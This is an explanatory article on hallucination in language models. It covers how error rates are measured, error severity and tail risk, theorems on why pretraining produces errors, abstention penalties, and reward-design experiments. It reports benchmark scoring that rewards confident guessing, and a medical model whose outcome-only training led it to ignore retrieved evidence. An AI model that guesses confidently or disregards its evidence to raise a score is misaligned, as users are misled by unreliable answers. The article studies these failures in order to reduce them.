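# Average hallucination rate and rare severe errors in language model training

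## Error rate, severity and the tail of worst outcomes

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting it a piece at a time. The text reads fluently whether or not it is true. When a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact, researchers call that statement a hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods". They asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three were wrong. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

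Developers mostly track how often models hallucinate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model's release, compares models by the share of answers with any factual error, using conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong. The measure doesn't account for harm, so a wrong publication date and a wrong drug dose would each count once. A model's score can therefore improve even if its rare, damaging errors do not become less common. In medicine and law, these errors matter most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, judged that current techniques reduce failure rates "but not to the level required in many high-stakes settings".

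### What the rate counts

"Average hallucination rate" can mean either the per-answer rate, which is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucination, or the per-claim rate, which is the share of factual claims across all answers that are hallucinations.

The share of answers that contain a hallucination can be more than ten times the share of claims that are hallucinated. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) measured both rates for eight retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which look up passages of law and give them to a language model to write the answer. On 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a system that paired keyword search with GPT-5 hallucinated in 1.5% of its claims and 20.1% of its answers. Its answers averaged 17.9 claims, so even a low rate per claim left many answers with at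 least one hallucination. A system that paired another search method with GPT-4 hallucinated in 3.0% of its claims but also in 20.1% of its answers, because its answers were much shorter.

Neither figure shows how the bad claims are distributed across answers. Each of those two systems gave 30 answers containing a hallucination. The GPT-5 system had the lower rate per claim, but 15 of its 30 answers had two or more bad claims, compared with only three of the GPT-4 system's. The rates also depend on what counts as an error. Das and colleagues include claims that the evidence fails to support, even if it doesn't contradict them. When they count only contradicted claims, the GPT-5 system's rate per answer drops to 10.7%.

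### Severity, abstention and calibration

Severity is how much harm an error does if someone acts on it, and it depends on the setting. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity limit, and that overstating the limit is worse than a small mistake in helping a student study.

Researchers have to choose a scale to count severe errors, so an error that is severe in one study may not be severe in another. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, grade orthodontic advice by what a clinician who followed it would do, so an invented treatment protocol ranks far above an invented citation. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, uses a scale from 0 to 4 whose top end is the confident assertion of invented information, so the same citation would probably rank near the top.

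A model can also avoid an error by abstaining, for example by answering "I don't know". Whether this helps its score on a test depends on the error penalty, L. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks in effect set L to 0, so a guess never scores worse than abstaining. Abstention also makes the error rate ambiguous. If a model declines 50 of 100 questions and gets 10 of the rest wrong, its error rate is 10% of all questions but 20% of those it attempted, and published figures use both denominators.

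A model is well calibrated when its confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. The standard analogy is a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Good calibration helps a model or its user decide when to abstain, but it doesn't limit how severe the errors are. A perfectly calibrated model that is 99% confident about each of 1,000 drug doses will still get about ten wrong, and those errors could be trivial or lethal.

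### How developers train a model

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model processes a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to give the token that came next a higher probability. It does this by minimizing the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens. This average does not depend on harm, so a digit in a drug dose counts the same as an equally well-predicted digit in a page number. Pre-training produces a base model, which is not yet an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that may respond to a quiz question with "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions in its training text are usually followed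 by more of them.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. The text predictor starts to behave like a system that answers questions. Developers can also use this early stage to teach the model to abstain, by including examples that say "I don't know".

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model learns from its own attempts. It produces answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and say which they prefer, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences and supply the reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the model being trained drifts too far from its starting point. According to *What Broke & Why*, the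 weakness of this method is that the second model can give high scores to flattery or padding. Developers can replace the second model with a program when a program can check the outcome, such as whether a maths answer matches or a piece of code passes its tests. Either way, the standard goal is the highest average reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a safety constraint applies to an average, very safe answers can offset rare harmful ones, so the harmful ones persist. A check that returns only right or wrong also gives a trivial mistake and a dangerous one the same score.

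### Two invented models

In an invented example, models A and B each give 10,000 answers. The penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a minor error and 1,000 for a severe error.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 (5%) | 200 (2%) |
| Severe errors among them | 5 | 20 |
| Total cost | 5,495 | 20,180 |
| Average cost of the worst 10 answers | 500.5 | 1,000 |

B is clearly the better model by average hallucination rate per answer, but it is nearly four times worse when errors are weighted by severity. Its 20 severe errors account for 20,000 of its weighted total of 20,180, and its other 180 errors add only 180.

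This comparison depends heavily on the figure of 1,000, which one could reasonably dispute. If a severe error were only 21 times as bad as a minor one, the two models would tie at 600 each, and below 21, B would be better. So whether the average rate misleads depends on how much worse severe errors are, which depends partly on values and partly on where people use the model. For a chatbot that helps with pub quizzes, B may well be the right choice.

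The last row of the table describes the tail, the small fraction of outputs with the worst outcomes. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes that make up a chosen fraction of the total. Here the fraction is 0.1%, or ten answers. A's worst ten are its five severe errors and five minor ones, with a combined severity of 5,005. B's worst ten are all severe.

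The choice of fraction can change how the models compare. Over the worst five answers, CVaR is 1,000 for both models. Over the worst 100, it is about 51 for A and 201 for B. Over all 10,000, CVaR is the ordinary average, 0.55 for A and 2.02 for B. When a study reports a single CVaR figure, it's worth asking why it used that fraction.

### The tail across prompts and the tail within a prompt

Suppose that B's 10,000 answers were replies to 10,000 different prompts, each used once. The 20 severe errors could have occurred because 20 of the prompts produce a severe error every time, or because 2,000 of them each produce one 1% of the time. Either case would give about 20 severe errors in this test.

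Real models show signs of two kinds of tail. The worst outcomes form a tail across prompts when they are concentrated in particular questions, and a tail within a prompt when they are occasional bad answers to a question the model usually handles.

Allaf and Ozcan asked five models the same 100 orthodontic questions and found that severe errors tended to occur on the same questions, whichever model was answering. They measured this with the intra-class correlation, which is near 0 when answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and near 1 when they are almost identical. It was 0.83 for errors that could change a treatment decision and 0.07 for hallucinations of any kind. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, because its main category of severe error could only apply to questions that contained something made up, such as a protocol that does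 not exist. Each model answered each question only once, so the study does not measure variation between repeated answers.

Variation between repeated answers is easy to find. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for one researcher's PhD dissertation, all of them wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this behaviour confabulation, in which a model lacks the knowledge to support any answer and so gives incompatible ones from one attempt to the next. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) uses a broader term, factual instability, which also covers answers that change with the wording of the question. It warns that a model can have a lower headline hallucination rate and still be unreliable on some kinds of question.

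A method that reduces one kind of tail error may not reduce the other. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that has the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. This can catch an error that appears on 1% of attempts, because the second answer will usually differ. It cannot catch a dangerous answer that the model gives to the same question every time.

Training objectives differ in the same way. Liu and colleagues, who work on harmful text rather than false statements, train a model on the worst share of its answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts. We can apply that calculation to the two versions of B, using the worst 1% of answers and leaving out minor errors. If 2,000 questions each go badly wrong 1% of the time, each contributes 1,000, and the average over all 10,000 questions is 200. If 20 questions always go wrong, the average is 2. The first average is a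 hundred times higher, even though the expected number of severe errors is the same in both cases. A developer could instead rank the questions by average severity and look at the worst 20. Their average is 1,000 when the questions always fail and 10 when they fail occasionally, which reverses the order. Both calculations are valid, but they measure different tails, so a training method that lowers one of these numbers may barely change the other.

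### Three patterns to look for

A change in training can affect a model's average hallucination rate and its severe errors in several combinations, three of which matter most for interpreting the evidence.

The average hallucination rate can fall while severe errors hold steady or increase. This divergence would occur if model B replaced model A, and anyone watching only the average would call it progress.

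Another is a trade, in which severe errors fall but minor errors or abstentions rise. Going from B back to A, for example, gives 15 fewer severe errors but 315 more minor ones. By the break-even figure of 21, this is worthwhile only if a severe error does more than 21 times as much harm as a minor one. A rise in abstentions is easier to overlook. A model that declined every medical question would make no severe medical errors and would probably have a lower average error rate, but it would give its users no medical help.

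In the remaining case, the average error rate and the number of severe errors fall together. If A improved from 500 wrong answers with 5 severe to 200 wrong answers with 2 severe, without abstaining more, the average rate would have been a good guide to severe errors. This may be common, because a model that has learned more should make fewer errors of every kind.

When total and severe errors both fall, the severe share can still rise, and this is easily mistaken for divergence. Suppose A went from 500 wrong answers with 5 severe to 200 wrong answers with 4 severe. The severe share of its errors would double from 1% to 2%, and a paper could truthfully report that the remaining errors are more severe, but users would meet fewer severe errors than before. Wang also reports a difference in share, finding that among models of one common design, the larger ones make fewer small slips and a relatively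 higher fraction of their errors are severe fabrications. Distinguishing divergence from a joint fall requires the number of severe errors per question asked and the number of questions the model declined.

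## Proofs about why models guess and what penalties change

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or abstain. In their April 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical account of why it so often guesses. Pre-training makes some false answers likely even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later, developers compare models by accuracy, which a guess can raise but not lower. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

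Their results use the per-answer rate and count an abstention as an answer without errors.

### From writing answers to judging them

The proof compares writing a valid answer with deciding whether a given answer is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. Writing is in a sense harder, because a writer who can't tell valid answers from invalid ones will sometimes produce invalid ones. The theorem makes this relationship precise, so statistical results about errors in yes/no classification also apply to hallucination.

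The proofs assume a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error. V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The training text comes from a probability distribution p that contains only valid texts. This assumption favours the model, since real training text contains mistakes. After pre-training, the model has its own probability distribution, p̂, over all the plausible texts. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to texts in E.

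Any such model can double as a classifier. If p̂ gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, label the text valid, and otherwise label it an error. To test this classifier, toss a coin for each test item. On heads, draw a text from p, which is always valid. On tails, pick one of the errors at random. The share of items that the classifier gets wrong is err_iiv. Theorem 1 then holds for any model:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

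The last term, δ, is a narrow measure of miscalibration. It covers only the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and it is the gap between their total probability under the model and their total probability under the training distribution.

Suppose a model has to state a person's birthday that its training text never mentioned. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the cutoff is 1/364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just under the cutoff, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies only the correct date, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. By the theorem, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual error rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

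The proof handles texts above and below the cutoff separately. Above it, the texts that the classifier misclassifies are errors that the model generates with a probability of more than 1/|E| each. Each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the classifier's test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the cutoff, the mistakes are valid texts to which the model assigns too little probability. Suppose the training distribution puts 30% of its probability on them. A calibrated model must then also put 30% of its probability below the cutoff. But there are only |V| valid texts, and each gets at most 1/|E| there, so together they get at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the 30% must go to errors.

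### Facts that appear once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help with the next. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary, and their Theorem 3 gives a floor for how often a base model gets them wrong. The training data consist of N examples, each pairing a question with an answer or an abstention. A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

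err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

The 20% floor is approximate because it leaves out the terms the theorem subtracts. With 100 million training examples, the term for wrong answers subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the term for sampling error subtracts 1.5, so the floor for a perfectly calibrated model is 18%. With 10,000 examples, the sampling term alone is 90 points, so the theorem sets no floor.

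In the proof, a model can memorize every fact it has seen, including the singletons, which it saw only once. The errors come from facts it has never seen, and the number of singletons is used only to estimate how many of those there are. This way of estimating goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

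The rest of the proof relies on what Kalai and colleagues call the "key trick". The training data contain no information about the answers to unseen questions, so one can imagine drawing those answers at random after training. A classifier fixed before the draw will, on average, be wrong on about half of them, and the factor of 2 in Theorem 1 cancels that half. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so no proof could raise this lower bound by much.

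The singleton rate depends on how often the training text mentions a fact, not on the consequences of getting it wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest dates in obituaries and details in town meeting notes as typical facts that appear only once. A drug interaction that appears in a single case report would count the same way. The theorem is compatible with a field whose dangerous facts are mostly well covered, where the unavoidable errors will be mostly trivial, and with one whose dangerous facts are mostly obscure, where they will be mostly serious.

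It is also only a lower bound, so models can make more errors than it implies. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, and capitals appear many times in training text, which fits the theory. But the titles of books and articles also appear many times, on personal web pages, CVs and publication servers, and models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues think this may be because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

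Their clearest example of a poor model is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s. It predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it uses only "out of" to predict the next word in both cases. It can't distinguish when to write "her mind" from when to write "his mind", so it will be wrong at least half the time however much text it is trained on.

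Duplicating every fact that appears only once in the training data would reduce the singleton rate to zero, but it would give the model no information about the facts missing from the data. It would also break the theorem's assumption that examples are drawn independently, so experiments are needed to determine whether repetition helps.

### Calibration and the way out through abstention

These theorems define calibration differently. A model is calibrated if it gives groups of texts about as much probability as the training distribution does, and pre-training pushes models towards this. Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to the texts above the cutoff, and the training distribution gives them 60%. Scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would improve the model's predictions, so good training should already have made that adjustment. Charts in OpenAI's September 2025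 preprint of the paper show that GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pre-training and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

Abstaining lets a model avoid errors without violating the bound, because it makes the model miscalibrated. In the unknown birthday example, suppose the model always answers "I don't know", although the training text never does so for questions like this. Its error rate is zero. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 and the training distribution gives it 0, so δ is 1. With two valid answers, the true date and the abstention, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 2/364 − 1. This is negative, so any error rate satisfies it.

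This is why Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". The preprint describes a simple system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

Adding abstentions to the pre-training text isn't enough to teach a model to abstain when it lacks the answer, because the model can match their overall frequency without learning that. If 30% of the answers to birthday questions in the text are abstentions, a calibrated model will learn to abstain on about 30% of such questions. In the construction that Kalai and colleagues use to show that their floor is tight, the model abstains on 30% of the birthdays it doesn't know and guesses the other 70%.

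Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that calibration should become a primary target of training and evaluation. They use "calibration" for several properties, including whether a model's samples match a specified distribution, which is close to what δ measures, and whether its confidence reflects correctness. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure can do badly on the first and well on the second, so both groups could approve of it despite their apparent disagreement.

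Neither property measures hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gets every answer wrong and reports 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero.

### The penalty at which guessing stops paying

Later training could in principle remove the errors that pre-training leaves. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores work against this because they set the error penalty at 0. Even a random guess at a birthday will be right one time in 365, so on average it scores higher than abstaining, which always scores 0.

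"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that could give any credit for "I don't know". Even WildBench may favour guessing, because its instructions assign 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations.

A higher penalty changes the calculation. With an error penalty of L and a probability q of being right, a model's expected score from answering is

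q × 1 − (1 − q) × L

This beats the zero for abstaining when q is greater than L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues call that value the threshold, t.

| Error penalty (L) | Answer only if confidence is above (t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

Giving t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentives as penalizing errors, because it only shifts and rescales the scores. A model that gets 75% credit for abstaining should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, just as it should when errors lose 3 points.

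Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in some school exams. Kalai and colleagues' new proposal is for benchmarks to state the scoring rule with each question, which they call an open rubric. Under a closed rubric, the model receives only the question, so it has no information about whether a wrong guess will lose no points or nine.

### When some errors cost more than others

The threshold formula works for a single question with any penalty, but using one penalty for questions with very different stakes causes problems.

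If a wrong answer to a dosage question deserves a penalty of 99, a model that is 90% confident should abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 99, or −9. But if developers trained the model with a penalty of 1 for every error, and it learned the matching 50% threshold, it would answer, because its expected score under that penalty is 0.9 − 0.1, or +0.8. Developers could raise the penalty to 99 for every error, but the model would then refuse to name a film's director unless it was 99% sure.

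Counting all errors equally can also lead a model to decline the wrong questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets two questions and may decline only one. It is 50% confident about a trivia question, where an error has a severity of 1, and 95% confident about a dosage question, where an error has a severity of 100.

| Question the model declines | Expected number of errors | Expected harm |
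|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.05 | 5 |
| Dosage | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model that minimizes the number of errors declines to answer the trivia, where it is most likely to be wrong. A model that minimizes expected harm declines the dosage question instead, so it makes ten times as many errors as the first model but does a tenth of the harm. Both models would decline the trivia if a dosage error were less than ten times as harmful as a trivia error.

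This result depends partly on the limit of one abstention, which represents the pressure on developers to keep refusals rare. Without the limit, a model told both penalties would decline the dosage question, where the threshold is 99%, and would have the same expected score whether or not it attempted the trivia.

The example also ignores differences in the value of a right answer, which the scoring rule fixes at 1 for every question. Someone who urgently needs a dosage may gain far more from a right answer than a quiz player does. If a right dosage scores 10 and a wrong one scores −100, the threshold falls to 100/110, or about 91%, and a model with 95% confidence should answer. So a developer who wants training to account for severity has to estimate the benefits of right answers as well as the harm from wrong ones.

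Kalai and colleagues' theory leaves out severity, which they list as a limitation in their OpenAI preprint under the heading "A false trichotomy". The categories right, wrong and "I don't know" don't distinguish a small error from a large one. They write that penalties would ideally reflect real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

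That seems too pessimistic for some settings. A hospital that knows its application and its users could write a penalty of 99 into the instructions for every dosage question. The objection is stronger for a general chatbot, and Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a question. The model would have to infer the stakes. They suggest that tests with unstated, context-specific penalties could measure whether models can do this, but they don't run such a test in their own experiment.

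### What happened when the prompt stated the penalty

The experiment used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which a particular Mexican politician was vice president. In February 2026 the team put them to four frontier models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The notes to the team's code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 where the paper has GPT-5.)

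Each model answered under a closed rubric, which didn't mention scoring, and under open rubrics with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The team worded the penalties as rewards for abstaining. It also tested the safeguard of having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the model alone, then the figure with this safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score at L = 1, penalty not stated | Score at L = 1, penalty stated |
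|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under a closed rubric, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have rejected it. But it also reduced the share of wrong answers, which is the first column minus the second. Errors fell from about 28% of all questions to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5.

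Stating a penalty of 1 raised every model's score even without the safeguard. The effect was largest for Grok 4, whose score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and small for Gemini 3 Pro. With the penalty stated, adding the safeguard helped all four models at every level.

That includes a penalty of 0, where only accuracy counts, but the team changed the method for that case. It told the models never to abstain, and the safeguard picked the better of two answers. So the gain of between one and two points at 0 comes from having a second attempt, and it doesn't show that models can abstain without losing accuracy.

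The results at penalties of 3 and 9 matter more for severe errors. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at both levels, so a program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that more than 10% of the attempted answers were wrong, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. At a penalty of 3, more than 25% were wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, in all cases but one, but they still answered far too often.

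This suggests that announcing a high penalty may not be enough to control severe errors. The formula for the threshold assumes the model's confidence is accurate, so an overconfident model will give too many wrong answers even when the penalty is set correctly. The experiment can't show whether models would do better on questions where the danger of a wrong answer is obvious, because every question in a run had the same penalty and none of the errors had consequences.

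An earlier comparison between two smaller OpenAI models shows how much a ranking can depend on the penalty. OpenAI published these SimpleQA results in 2025:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini's, but it makes nearly three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error ranks GPT-5-thinking-mini higher. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51. Even GPT-5-thinking-mini would have scored slightly better at that penalty by declining every question, since 54% of its attempted answers were wrong.

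Kalai and colleagues later ran a similar comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, and added a condition where the prompt told the models that errors carried no penalty. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The model's low error rate therefore depended on a policy of abstaining, which one line in the prompt was enough to change.

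In both comparisons, the newer model makes far fewer errors and abstains far more often. Nobody graded the errors by severity. GPT-5-thinking-mini presumably declined the questions where its confidence was lowest, and as the dosage example shows, those aren't necessarily the questions where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because other models can abstain. Several authors have argued for stronger or weaker conclusions, and much of the disagreement results from differences in what they count as a hallucination and whether they let the model decline to answer.

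Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that bad calibration alone isn't enough to keep a model from hallucinating. They define innovation as a model's tendency to produce statements that weren't in its training data. They assume that true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and that the training data don't indicate which unseen statements are true. Under those assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone won't prevent it.

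This fits with models being able to avoid hallucinating by abstaining, since "I don't know" is hardly a new statement. But the assumption about unseen statements is strong. It is reasonable for birthdays, but a model that has learned to add can write a correct sum it has never seen.

Another argument comes from the theory of computation. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, restate and strengthen a 2024 theorem of this kind. Every language model is a computer program, and all computer programs can be listed, so one can define "right" answers that contradict each program on the list infinitely often. If those answers are correct, every model hallucinates on infinitely many questions, however its developers train it. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) adds another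 impossibility theorem and reviews related arguments, one of which links detecting hallucinations to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop.

Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice, because users may rarely ask any of the questions in an infinite set. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. The questions after the twentieth form an infinite set, but together they make up only about one in a million of the questions asked. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, a suitable method can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes.

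Their proof uses rote memorization, which they don't recommend. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet, their formula requires more than 10^30 examples. They reply that realistic assumptions about language would reduce this number, and that they only meant to show that the theory of computation isn't what makes today's models hallucinate. They seem to be right on that narrow point.

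Their result is about the probability of error, however, which doesn't determine how much harm the errors do. If the worst possible error does 1,000 units of harm, as in the earlier example of models A and B, a hallucination probability of 0.1% allows an expected harm of up to 1 unit per question. Model A made errors in 5% of its answers, but its average harm was only 0.55 units. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of rare errors can depend on the field of use.

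The proof's definition of hallucination can also overstate the harm. The memorizing program returns a blank for any unfamiliar question, and the proof allows every blank to count as a hallucination, although a blank would mislead nobody.

Xu (2025) raises a more practical objection in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. Xu distinguishes errors about facts in the training data, which developers can in principle correct, from errors in applying past experience to new cases. The world changes and new tasks appear, so no finite experience can guarantee that a generalization will hold. Xu agrees that answering "I don't know" would avoid many of these errors. But a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2, and if it abstains on everything it hasn't memorized, it can only retrieve old facts, as a search engine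 does. Xu thinks training a second model to catch the errors doesn't solve the problem, because the second model has to generalize too.

This shows that abstaining to avoid hallucination loses more right answers as the range of questions a model attempts grows. It doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, who claim only that a model can avoid hallucinating, not that it can do so without losing right answers. Abstaining whenever an answer is uncertain would make most models much less useful. Abstaining only where an error would be severe would lose far fewer right answers, but the model, or whoever writes its instructions, would have to recognize those questions in advance.

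## Experiments that change the reward in training

When Kalai and colleagues stated an error penalty in the prompt, the models still answered too often. Other researchers have changed the reward instead. They train copies of one model with different rewards and compare how often each copy is right, is wrong or abstains. Most of these studies calculate the per-answer rate over all questions, including those the model declined.

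### Right-or-wrong rewards

Maths training usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Like an accuracy score, this reward has no penalty for errors, so it favours guessing.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They tested the models on questions with no answer, such as a word problem with a key number removed. The prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or less after training.

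Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for declining them. After training on this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B declined 81% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 1% after ordinary training. It also declined 94% of unanswerable factual questions, although all its unanswerable training examples were maths problems. The smallest model barely changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

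The remedy usually lowered accuracy on solvable problems by at most five points, though the drop reached ten points on a set of only 40 problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

This remedy leaves the original incentive in place for questions that have an answer, where a wrong attempt and "I don't know" still both earn 0. The model learns to recognize questions that nobody could answer, which is different from recognizing questions that it will get wrong. A follow-up, *Abstain-R1* (2026), trains on the same unanswerable problems and also rewards a useful clarification after the model declines. Shi and colleagues did not measure how severe the errors were.

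In medicine, rewarding only outcomes can make answers less trustworthy even as the overall score improves. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical model that retrieves evidence before it answers. Training on outcomes alone raised its correctness score by 0.60 but lowered its factual support score by 0.43, because the model increasingly ignored the evidence it had retrieved. Adding a reward for faithfulness to the evidence raised factual support from 2.82 to 4.55 and left correctness almost unchanged. These average scores don't show whether the unsupported statements were dangerous.

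### A separate value for abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a reward with three values:

r = +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, −1 for a wrong answer

With an error penalty of 1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 50%. The experiment compared this reward with a binary one that gives −1 to both abstentions and errors.

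They trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of these studies use. The model writes a group of answers to each question. The training program calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

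Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. Under the binary reward both earn −1, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from them. The three-valued reward gives the abstention a higher score than the group average, so training makes abstaining more likely.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied retrieved documents with each one. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, including a version that used "I don't know" as the correct response to any question the model got wrong in all 256 attempts.

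| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" added | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-valued reward left half as many errors as the binary reward, but accuracy was about four points lower. The difference in errors was larger when the model had no documents and had to rely on memory. On average across four benchmarks, the binary reward raised the error rate from 53.1% to 63.3%, while the three-valued reward cut it to 20.5% and lowered accuracy by only about a point.

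Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. At +0.5, where answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 75% confidence, errors fell to 15.8%, but right answers also fell, to 50.5%. They preferred a reward of 0 because it gave the best result on their main measure, right answers minus wrong ones. That measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. If wrong answers had three times the weight, the model trained with +0.5 would score 3.1 points per 100 questions and the model trained with 0 would score −1.6. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Wei and colleagues counted every error equally and did not measure severity.

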